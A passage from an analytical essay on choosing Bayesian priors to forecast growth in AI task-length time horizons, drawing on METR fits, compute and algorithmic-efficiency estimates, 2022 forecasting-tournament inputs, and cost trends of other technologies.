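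The March correction removed the penalty, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. This has little effect on the 50% point of a model in the middle of the task range, because there are many tasks on both sides of that point. A strong model has few tasks beyond its 50% point, so its curve depends mostly on shorter tasks, where it usually succeeds. A shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a much longer task length. For example, if the 80% horizon stays at 70 minutes, lowering the slope from 0.60 to 0.56 raises the 50% horizon by 18%, from 11.8 to 13.9 hours.

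For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizon instead. Together, these errors made the trend look steeper. No forecaster had chosen this prior as a belief about growth. A forecaster using a flat prior on b would still have reported a prior weight of zero.

Drawing the slopes towards their average makes more sense than drawing them towards zero. METR tried this and tested it by cross-validation: it left out one family of tasks, fitted the curves to the rest, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every family. The predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger, up to the limit where all models share one slope. Of the methods METR compared, the shared slope predicted best on both of its measures. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests, and the shared slope beat METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 metrics. (Whether the curve should have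 this shape at all is a separate choice.)

A shared slope is a very strong prior, since it allows no variation between models, but METR did check this one against results the fit hadn't used. It also affects the forecast, lowering Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4. That is a difference of half a doubling, or two months at the five-model growth rate.

### The prior on noise

The scatter σ needs a prior too, and software often supplies one by default. A traditional choice is the inverse-gamma distribution on σ², which keeps the algebra simple. In a regression, giving this distribution a shape of p and a scale of q has the same effect as adding 2p observations whose squared distances from the line total 2q.

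With both settings at 0.001, this adds almost nothing. With both at 1, it adds two imaginary observations whose squared distances total 2, compared with only 0.284 for the five real models, though this choice may look equally harmless. The table compares these two settings with a half-Cauchy prior on σ with scale 1. Its last two columns use the tight and wide growth-rate priors from the previous section, both centred on 1.76.

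| Prior on the noise | Median σ (doublings) | 95% range for σ | Mean growth rate, tight prior | Mean growth rate, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma, both settings 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.17–1.15 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Inverse-gamma, both settings 1 | 0.72 | 0.42–1.66 | 1.82 | 2.30 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.40 | 0.19–1.26 | 1.88 | 2.62 |

Under the wide prior, changing the inverse-gamma settings from 0.001 to 1 delays the forecast milestone by almost four months, from September 2027 to January 2028, because the extra noise gives the prior more weight. The half-Cauchy is less sensitive to its scale. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases the median σ only from 0.40 to 0.45.

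Statisticians have mostly studied this choice for a different kind of spread, the variation between groups such as schools or hospitals. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, found serious problems with supposedly uninformative inverse-gamma priors and recommended the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, when there are few groups. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default for hierarchical models. The simulation results in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) are a little more mixed. Half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

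Their warnings about very small settings matter less for the five-model line. Data on groups can be compatible with no variation between the groups, and then the prior's behaviour near zero has a large effect. The five models clearly don't lie on a perfect line, so the data already rule out σ = 0, and the larger setting is the concern here.

### When the average date doesn't exist

A normal prior on the growth rate gives some probability to zero and negative growth. Under the wide prior, the chance of negative growth is about 4%. A negative rate produces a date in the past, and a rate of zero produces no date.

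Less obviously, rates just above zero make the average wait infinite. These rates can be split into bands: 0.01 to 0.1 doublings a year, 0.001 to 0.01, and so on. Each band is a tenth as probable as the one before, but its waits are ten times as long, so each adds the same amount to the average. That amount is nearly a year under the wide prior alone, and there are infinitely many bands.

A simulation will still print an average, because it draws only a finite number of growth rates. After the five models, with σ unknown, each band adds only about nine days, so the printed average can look stable for a long time and then jump when the simulation draws a rate very close to zero.

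The median avoids this problem. If we count zero or negative growth as "never", the median date is the date for the median growth rate, as long as that rate is positive. We can also cut the prior off below some minimum rate. The minimum has to be above zero, because cutting at zero removes the dates in the past but keeps the very long waits.

A lognormal prior, which is a normal distribution on the logarithm of b, also works, because its density falls so quickly near zero that the average wait is finite. One with a median of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms puts 95% of its probability between 0.66 and 4.7 doublings a year. It gives a median date of September 2028 for the 167-hour horizon, and a mean about four and a half months later. But a lognormal prior rules out stagnation, so a forecaster who thinks progress could stop should give that possibility its own probability.

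### Checking the dates a prior implies

Most people find it hard to judge whether a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of a growth rate is reasonable, but they can judge dates more easily. In a prior predictive check, the forecaster draws growth rates from the prior, before using the data, and converts each one into a milestone date.

Annan and Hargreaves show with an example why this conversion helps. Someone drops a stone from head height, and a colleague times the fall at 0.60 seconds with a stopwatch whose standard error is 0.25 seconds. Treating this measurement as a probability distribution for the true time assumes a flat prior on time. That distribution gives a 16% chance that the fall took less than 0.35 seconds, which would make the person dropping the stone less than 60 centimetres tall. The prior sounds harmless when stated in terms of time, but nobody would accept it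 after seeing what it implies about height.

The table does the same for five priors on the growth rate, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025. It leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend.

| Prior on the growth rate | 167 hours by the end of 2026 | After 2028 or never | After 2030 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 months, even over doubling time | 7% | 45% | 0% |
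| 2–12 months, even over the logarithm | 16% | 26% | 0% |
| 2–12 months, even over growth rate | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Normal, centre 1.76, standard deviation 1 | 0.3% | 44% | 21% |
| Lognormal, median 1.76, standard deviation 0.5 | 3% | 42% | 12% |

The last column contains zeros because even with a doubling time of 12 months, the slowest in the range, the horizon reaches 167 hours in November 2030. A forecaster who chose "anything from 2 to 12 months" to be cautious has therefore ruled out every later date. The last two priors have the same median and nearly the same chance of a date after 2028, but the normal prior makes a date after 2030 almost twice as probable.

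If these probabilities look wrong, the forecaster should change the prior before using the five models. Adjusting it afterwards until the posterior looks right would use the data twice.

The check also works for priors on other parts of the model. METR's penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, so half of the success curves drawn from it would show AI systems doing better on longer tasks. The inverse-gamma prior with both settings at 1 has a median σ of 1.2 doublings, so under this prior a typical model would miss the trend by a factor of 2.3.

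## Can growth in compute and spending supply a prior?

Developers train each generation of AI models with more computing power and better methods, and both have grown fairly steadily for years. If we know how fast these inputs grow and how much capability each increase brings, we can calculate how fast the time horizon should grow and use that as the centre of a prior. The AI Futures forecasting model also starts from inputs like these.

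The calculation is short:

b = (c + a) × e

Here c is the yearly growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a frontier model. The yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, a, measures how much less compute the same result takes as methods improve. Both are in factors of ten, so tenfold growth counts as 1 and fivefold growth as 0.70. They add up because doubling both compute and efficiency quadruples "effective compute". Each tenfold increase in effective compute brings e doublings of the horizon.

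If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, then c + a = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 factors of ten a year. The simplest way to get e is to pick the value that reproduces a past trend. METR's line through the models since 2019 rises by 1.86 doublings a year, so e = 1.86 ÷ 1.18 = 1.58.

Multiplying out a chain fitted this way returns 1.86 again. We learn something new from it only if an input changes or if we get e from something other than the horizon trend.

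### Compute and money

Training compute is the best-measured input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Across that interval, b would range only from 1.7 to 2.0 if the other two numbers were held fixed. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025, so the 5x figure may not describe most of the models in the five-model example.

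Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. According to the dashboard, the cost of training runs rises 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x, which together increase compute about 5.2x a year.

The industry as a whole is growing more slowly than frontier training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies increase their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and that total AI capital expenditure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the dashboard's figure for annual growth in the computing power of new chips sold. Frontier training runs have been growing by 0.70 factors of ten a year, while the computing power of new chips sold has grown by 0.40.

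### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3x to 60x a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute, which also counts gains from better chips and larger investments, grows about 10x a year, and calls that conservative. Multiplying the 5x and 3x above gives 15x.

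Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. They found that efficiency gains shared by all developers were 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. In the same data, the training compute of the smallest model to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The 7.5x figure is more relevant to a frontier forecast, because the larger figures measure the fall in compute needed to match an old result.

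The gains from better algorithms also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at 10^16 operations of training compute, a decade of progress may have brought a 20-fold gain (1.35x a year), compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold (2.7x a year). Most of the measured gain at 2023 compute levels came from the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer. If better algorithms pay off mainly at large scale, then algorithmic progress (a) depends partly on compute growth (c), and slower compute growth would reduce both.

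Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates that ranged from 1.1x to 3.2x a year and got 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Half the weight goes to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. That isn't quite what our chain needs, but the training-side estimates in the pool aren't higher.

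*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives the widest range. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates efficiency growth at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. If we keep c at 0.70 and e at 1.58, b ranges from 1.1 to 3.8 doublings a year, and the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between March 2027 and May 2030.

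Even this wide prior excludes some things. Compute growth alone supplies the 1.1, so a standstill would require developers to stop scaling up or compute to stop helping. Doubling times shorter than about three months are also improbable, and METR's fastest fit, 4.1 doublings a year since 2024, falls just outside the range. If we treat the range as a 95% interval of a normal prior, the prior weight is 37% with the five models of 2025, and the milestone moves from July to August 2027. (That calculation counts some evidence twice, because the 1.86 trend behind e already includes those five models.)

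### The circularity

The spread from 1.1 to 3.8 also has a less obvious problem. Ho and colleagues couldn't observe efficiency directly, so they estimated it in two steps:

1. Compare models of different sizes within one family, which share the same training methods, to see how much capability extra compute brings.
2. Subtract compute's contribution from the growth in frontier capability, and count the remainder as efficiency.

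If compute adds little capability, more of the progress is attributed to efficiency, so a low e (the capability gained from compute) always comes with a high a (the growth in efficiency). The model families were three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Under the paper's own conversion from its capability scale to time horizons, LLaMA 3.1 implies about 1.5 doublings per factor of ten of compute, with an efficiency estimate of 20x a year. LLaMA 2 implies about 2.5 doublings, with an estimate of 4x. With compute growing 5x a year, both pairs give about 3 doublings a year.

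Most of the disagreement between families disappears once each efficiency estimate is paired with the e it came from. That leaves the growth of the capability scale itself, which was the starting point. If we hold e fixed, the 1x to 50x range makes the prior look too wide, but pairing the numbers correctly turns the input-based prior into an extrapolation of past capability.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates efficiency growth at about 3.5x a year by subtracting compute's contribution from METR's horizon trend. Putting that estimate and the paper's value of e back into the chain with 5x compute gives 1.9 doublings a year, almost exactly METR's trend. A forecaster who adopted both numbers would have hardly any evidence that wasn't already in METR's chart.

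### Less circular estimates

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of e is more useful than their estimate of efficiency because it doesn't rely on release dates. They compared time horizon with training compute within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that horizons rose with compute to the power of 0.454. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454 = 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings. The averages of Ho and colleagues imply about 2.1 doublings.

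There is also a theoretical reason to expect such a relationship. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n independent steps, each with a small probability ε of failure. The chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, and setting it to one half gives

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, that length rises as the same power. This argument explains the shape of the relationship between compute and task length, but it doesn't give the exponent or account for systems noticing and repairing some of their mistakes in real tasks.

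We can now build a chain without METR's trend over time. It uses 5x compute growth, Tadepalli's pooled efficiency range, whose sources don't use time horizons, and the two estimates of e:

| Efficiency growth per year | Growth rate b if e = 1.5 | Growth rate b if e = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2.5x | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 7.5x | 2.4 | 3.2 |

A normal prior with centre 2.2 and standard deviation 0.5 roughly covers these values. With the five models, the prior gets 53% of the weight, the posterior mean is 2.6, and the milestone moves from July to October 2027. I think this is about the best prior that current input data can supply. It is useful because the estimates come mostly from outside the horizon series and suggest that the pace of 2025 was somewhat faster than the inputs would explain.

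The estimates of e are the weakest part. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of their horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does. Ho and colleagues' conversion also comes from METR's horizons, though it is based on models' scores rather than their dates. All the model families are open and predate most of the recent work on training models to reason. A standard deviation of 0.5 doesn't fully allow for the possibility that frontier models in 2026 respond to compute differently.

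### Foreseeing a slowdown

The best argument for using inputs such as chips, power and money is that they can show a change in growth before it appears in horizons. A trend fitted only to past horizons can't do this. Companies have to plan inputs years ahead. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the compute available in 2028 is already under construction or at least on order.

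Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock tripled. At those rates, two companies that start with 20% would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could only grow as fast as the total. To sustain 4x growth, the world would then have to more than double its AI capital expenditure every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion by 2030, around 7% of today's gross world product. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

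Training time is another limit. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. They could then use more chips at once, but they would still face the limits on chips and money.

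To see how this affects a forecast, suppose compute growth drops from 5x to 2.5x a year at the start of 2029, and b is 1.86 until then.

| After the start of 2029 | Growth rate b | One working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1.86 | July 2028 | March 2034 |
| Compute slows, efficiency still grows 3x | 1.38 | July 2028 | January 2036 |
| Compute slows, efficiency slows in proportion | 1.06 | July 2028 | March 2038 |

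The nearer milestone comes before the slowdown, so its forecast date doesn't change. Accounting for the slowdown adds little to forecasts for the next two years, but for the 2030s it can matter more than the choice between the tight and wide priors did earlier.

The gap between the last two rows depends on what drives efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers need compute for experiments above all, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. When they add human researchers as a second input, horizon growth falls by 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows from about 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Their data also give slight evidence that returns to compute diminish at the top end. Allowing for this lengthens the delay for a one-week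 horizon from two years to seven.

These results assume that AI doesn't take over AI research. Tadepalli models what happens if it does, holding the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed. Progress accelerates by itself in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues think matter most. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variation in whether progress accelerates. So a forecaster who expects compute to slow should lower the prior but also widen it, with some of the extra width on the side of faster growth.

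Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models in their data, and they expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth does. But their data end in March 2025, and compute has been a poor guide to at least one major change since 2020. According to Epoch AI, its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch estimates that training compute grew by a steady 5x a year over the whole period. An input-based forecast made in early 2024 would probably have missed the speed-up, because the speed-up came from a new method that nobody could yet count as a gain in efficiency.

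### What forecasters expected in 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts predicted training spending and algorithmic efficiency, among other things. The institute and Rose Hadshar later put these forecasts into Epoch's Direct Approach model, which estimates when developers will have enough effective compute to build AI that transforms the economy.

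Epoch's defaults had spending on the largest training runs growing 34–91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6–11%. Epoch had efficiency improving by 0.21–0.65 factors of ten a year, compared with 0.09–0.2 for the superforecasters. The model's median date was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters', and spending growth made the largest difference.

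The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's were 80% intervals, and the tournament's came from median forecasts at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The spending forecasts covered 2024 to 2050, and the efficiency question was about image classification.

Several forecasters gave low estimates because they thought that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that the technology industry was running out of easy money, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team noted that gains as fast as a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over seven years usually revert to the mean. Others expected competition between rich companies to push spending up.

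In October 2023, a year after the tournament closed, Epoch AI raised its default for spending growth to 146–246% a year. It had based the earlier range on the largest training runs, but decided that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide. It also raised its efficiency range to 0.24–0.78. The current version of the model has a median date of 2029, though the model has also changed in other ways.

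The dashboard's 3.5x a year is growth of 250%, slightly above even the revised range. Spending that grows 11% a year from 2024 to 2050 rises about 15-fold, and at 3.5x a year the same rise takes just over two years. The superforecasters' range could still be right over the full period, but spending would have to level off almost immediately and stay there for decades. Their efficiency forecasts are harder to judge because they are about image classification, and progress in language models doesn't show whether they are right.

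Our chain converts these inputs into growth rates for the time horizon. The table uses e = 1.58 and, in every row, today's growth of 49% a year in chip performance per dollar. We add the low ends together and the high ends together, which makes the ranges somewhat too wide.

| Source of inputs | Spending growth per year | Efficiency (factors of ten per year) | Growth rate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 6–11% | 0.09–0.20 | 0.5–0.7 |
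| Experts, 2022 | 6–20% | 0.15–0.23 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Direct Approach, original defaults | 34–91% | 0.21–0.65 | 0.8–1.7 |
| Direct Approach, since October 2023 | 146–246% | 0.24–0.78 | 1.3–2.4 |

METR's long-run trend of 1.86 lies above the first three ranges, and the five-model rate of 3.1 lies above all four.

The superforecasters' range would have hurt the forecast as much by being narrow as by being too low. If we treat 0.46 to 0.66 (the unrounded range) as a 90% interval, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.06 and gets 99% of the weight against the five models. The posterior mean would be 0.59, barely above the prior's centre of 0.56, after a year in which the horizon grew about five times as fast. The superforecasters weren't asked about the horizon itself, and they might well have given a wider range for it. But a forecaster who multiplies narrow input ranges together still ends up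 with this prior, because the calculation leaves out the chance that the spending assumptions as a whole are wrong.

The tournament's participants didn't fully accept the model's output either. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, superforecasters gave 3.75%. For experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Participants may have doubted that enough compute would by itself produce transformative AI, or they may never have connected their answers about spending with their views on AI.

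## Can the history of other technologies supply a prior?

Another way to choose a prior is to ignore what drives AI and ask how fast technologies usually improve. If AI is one more draw from a group of comparable technologies, which forecasters call a reference class, the spread of improvement rates across that class becomes the prior on AI's growth rate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) treat any given technology this way, "as being drawn from an ensemble", which lets long records of other technologies help forecast one with a short record.

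A prior based on other technologies is attractive because AI's own record is short, but someone has to choose which technologies to include. Depending on that choice, forecasts based on the same five models from 2025 put the 167-hour milestone in 2027, 2031 or the 2060s.

### How fast costs fall

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly unit costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk. They kept the 53 whose costs fell significantly and dropped the other 13, which include corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity (whose cost rose). They measure rates as yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost. Dividing the yearly fall in that logarithm by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives how many times a year the amount a dollar buys doubles.

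| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 1.21 | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.84 | 14 months |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.72 | 17 months |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.65 | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.52 | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6 years |
| Photovoltaics | 0.10 | 0.14 | 7 years |
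| Milk | 0.02 | 0.03 | 35 years |

The median rate for the 53 technologies is 0.07, or 0.10 doublings a year, so the cost halves about once a decade. METR's long-run rate of 1.86 doublings a year is higher than all 53. It is 18 times the median and 1.5 times the rate for DNA sequencing.

The rates also fall into two groups. Five technologies, all in electronics, optics or genomics, improve by more than half a doubling a year. The next fastest, polyester fibre, improves a third as fast as laser diodes. An average over all 53 technologies mostly reflects industrial chemicals, which make up most of the sample because an old collection of chemical prices happened to be available.

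Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to cover technology much more completely by sorting all US patents into 1,757 domains and predicting each domain's improvement rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. According to MIT News, the predicted rates run from 2% a year, for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, to 216%. If 216% is ordinary yearly growth, the fastest domain doubles 1.7 times a year, slightly less than METR's long-run rate. If it is a logarithmic rate like Farmer and Lafond's, the domain doubles 3.1 times a year, the same as the five-model rate. Either way, AI would be among the fastest few domains. This is less strange given that the fastest domains are mostly software. But these rates are predictions from patents, so they are weaker evidence than measured costs.

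### How well past trends predicted

A list of rates is useful for forecasting only if the rates persist. Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if later data were unknown. From each possible date, they averaged the latest five yearly changes in log cost and extended that average forward. The 53 series allow 8,212 such forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

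To pool errors from calm and turbulent technologies, they divided each error by the volatility K of its own series, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Under a random walk with drift, the variance of the scaled errors should then be proportional to the part of their formula that depends on time, with τ and m now in years:

τ + τ²/m

The errors did grow with distance in this way. The squared errors were also about twice as large as a random walk with independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond explain this by shocks that carry over into the following year, so that one unusually good year tends to follow another. They chose the strength of this carry-over to match the errors. The value estimated from the individual series is much smaller and doesn't match them.

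A prior can shrink only the second term, so the table shows the most that a perfect prior could help a forecaster who has five yearly changes to work from. The table leaves out the carry-over.

| Years ahead | Error variance with the drift estimated | Error variance with the drift known | Cut in the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 42% |
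| 20 | 100 | 20 | 55% |

A prior matters less when there are more data. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules in 2030 from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. If the average fall of 10% a year continued, modules would become about 82% cheaper, but they still gave a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Uncertainty about the underlying rate of change accounts for only a third of the variance in that forecast.

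In the hindcasts, trend forecasts somewhat overestimated progress more than 11 years ahead, though few series are long enough to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes the opposite error for six energy technologies, whose costs fell faster than both experts and trend models predicted. Neither result is a good reason to shift a forecast for AI up or down.

### Task length is not a cost

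Farmer and Lafond's rates describe unit cost, whereas METR's describe task length. Even for one technology, the rate depends on what we measure. Transistors per chip have doubled about every two years, or 0.5 times a year, but transistors per dollar doubled 0.72 times a year. For hard disks, density improved faster than cost. *The real cost of sequencing* puts density growth at roughly one doubling a year, compared with 0.84 for cost.

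The problem is worse for a capability scale because we can stretch it. If we reported the square of the time horizon, every doubling would count as two, and AI would appear to improve at 3.7 doublings a year instead of 1.86 even though AI itself had not changed. Tadepalli makes the same point about the level of technology in economic models, which "has no natural units". The price of a transistor is at least an amount that people pay, but nobody has shown that doubling a task's length doubles anything else about it.

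Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, in the sense that it could complete tasks of any length. If AI reaches that point on a particular date, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially before then. A falling cost has no equivalent point on a logarithmic scale, because it would have to reach zero.

We can partly avoid this problem by measuring AI in the units of the reference class, as the cost of a fixed result. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of computing power per dollar at 1.5x a year over six decades, and the fall in the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier at 3x a year. Together they make that fixed result 4.5 times cheaper each year, which is 2.2 doublings. So AI still comes out ahead of all 53 technologies when the units match, and the choice of scale can't be the whole explanation. (The 2.2 is probably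 on the high side, because it measures the cost of matching an old result.)

Cost data can also miss improvements in quality, as Farmer and Lafond point out for television sets, which improved enormously. They also dropped the series that weren't improving. That hardly changes the median, which would be 0.09 doublings a year with all 66 series, but it removes nearly all the evidence about stagnation. Building a prior from the remaining 53 therefore means assuming that the technology will keep improving.

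### Allowing for faster inputs

AI may also differ from most other technologies because its inputs are growing unusually fast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares doubling times for measures of AI performance, research and investment with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, and finds that several are growing faster. If progress depends on inputs, we should adjust for their faster growth when comparing AI with other technologies.

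Wright's law is one prior drawn from the history of other technologies. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost instead falls by a constant percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues tested both, along with four other proposed laws, on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted badly, a sign that it had too many parameters for such short series. Forecast accuracy depended about ten times as much on the technology as on which of the remaining laws they used.

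The two laws perform alike because cumulative production itself usually grows exponentially. Then

rate of improvement = ω × growth rate of cumulative production

where ω, the experience exponent, is the number of times the cost halves per doubling of cumulative production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated both numbers for 51 technologies. In the median technology, cumulative production grew by about 14% a year and ω was 0.61. For transistors, production grew by about 80% a year and ω was 0.85.

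The training compute of frontier models grows 5x a year, or 2.32 doublings. If we let it stand in for cumulative production, and the time horizon for what a dollar buys, the median exponent gives

b = 0.605 × 2.32 = 1.40 doublings a year

The middle half of the exponents, from 0.38 to 0.85, gives rates of 0.9 to 2.0. METR's long-run rate of 1.86 was faster than all 53 cost trends, but it falls within this range. So AI's long-run progress looks fairly ordinary given the amount of extra computing that developers use.

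The five-model rate of 3.1 would need an exponent of 1.34, and only four of the 51 technologies have a higher one: cars, milk, isopropyl alcohol and neoprene rubber. Production of each grew by less than 3% a year. Lafond and colleagues warn that their correction for production before the records begin inflates the exponents of technologies that grow this slowly, so these four are poor evidence that AI could keep up such a rate.

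The result depends on what we count as experience. If we count all the AI computing power in operation, which has been tripling each year, the central rate drops from 1.4 to about 1.0. Progress may also increase inputs, because cheaper products sell more and AI systems that improve quickly attract money for bigger training runs. If so, the exponent partly reflects this effect, and increasing inputs faster would bring less progress than it implies.

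### Three classes, five models

The table turns each class into a lognormal prior and combines it with the five models of 2025, treating the noise σ as unknown.

| Reference class | Median growth rate, prior only | Median with five models | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 53 cost trends | 0.10 | 0.12 | around 2068 |
| The five fastest cost trends | 0.76 | 0.87 | 2031 |
| Experience exponents × compute growth | 1.40 | 2.7 | October 2027 |

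The first row is absurd, but its arithmetic is correct. Under a lognormal prior fitted to all 53 rates, a technology improving as fast as METR's long-run trend would turn up about once in 2,000 draws. The five horizons are then more likely to have risen by luck, with models scattering by about a full doubling around an almost flat line. If we fix the noise, σ, at 0.31, luck can no longer explain the rise, and the same prior gives a median of 2.5 doublings a year and a milestone in November 2027. Changing the assumption about noise moves the forecast by 40 years, so the forecast isn't worth much.

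Including data on METR's older models would also overturn the 2068 date, since horizons have been rising quickly since 2019. But a forecaster who adds that data is no longer relying on the reference class for the rate. The second row looks more reasonable only because we chose its members for being fast, after seeing that AI is fast. Its five members also provide very little evidence about how much faster a sixth could be.

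The third class is the easiest to defend because it adjusts for the most obvious difference between AI and polyester fibre. Its prior has a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 4.5 doublings a year, wide enough that data from five models can shift it substantially. The resulting date matches that from the input-based prior, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both priors use the same 5x figure for compute.

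Even a wide class of technologies can keep a forecaster from reading too much into a short run of data. The cost of photovoltaics fell by 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 15%. In 95% of five-year windows, such a technology would show something between a slight rise in cost and a fall more than twice as fast as the true rate. People pay most attention to a technology during its fast stretches, so the windows that prompt forecasts tend to overstate the rate. The 2025 pace of 3.1 may be such a stretch, or AI may really have sped up. We can't tell which from the history of other technologies, but that history is a reason to give the slower long-run rate some weight.

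### Volatility carries over better than speed

Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are also more volatile. In logarithmic units, their fitted line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

and it accounts for 87% of the variation in K. They know of no reason to have expected this. It may be a trade-off between risk and return, or fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

The ratio of volatility to speed is more useful for AI than the speed alone, because stretching the scale doesn't affect it. Squaring the horizon would double both K and b and leave K/b as it was. The ratio also determines how far shocks can move a milestone date. If the date is τ years away, shocks alone give it a standard deviation of roughly

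(K/b) × √τ years

For the five fastest technologies, K/b ranges from 0.48 for transistors to 0.99 for DNA sequencing. A random walk fitted to the five AI models gives about 0.47, which suggests that AI has been roughly as regular as transistors, though five points are too few to be sure.

The five-model trend reaches the working-month milestone in 1.6 years. Ratios between 0.48 and 0.99 give that date a standard deviation of 7 to 15 months, so an 80% range would be two to four times as wide as the range of March to December 2027 that came from uncertainty in the slope alone. These figures somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because part of the scatter is temporary. But the usual straight-line forecast leaves out lasting shocks entirely, and most technologies with long records have had them.

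The hindcasts also help decide how much of AI's past to use. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, the forecasts kept improving, about as much as they should if each technology's underlying rate is constant. Trends did break, but not often or badly enough for older data to make the forecasts worse. This favours using METR's longer series over the five models of 2025, unless there is specific evidence of a break. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is some evidence of one.

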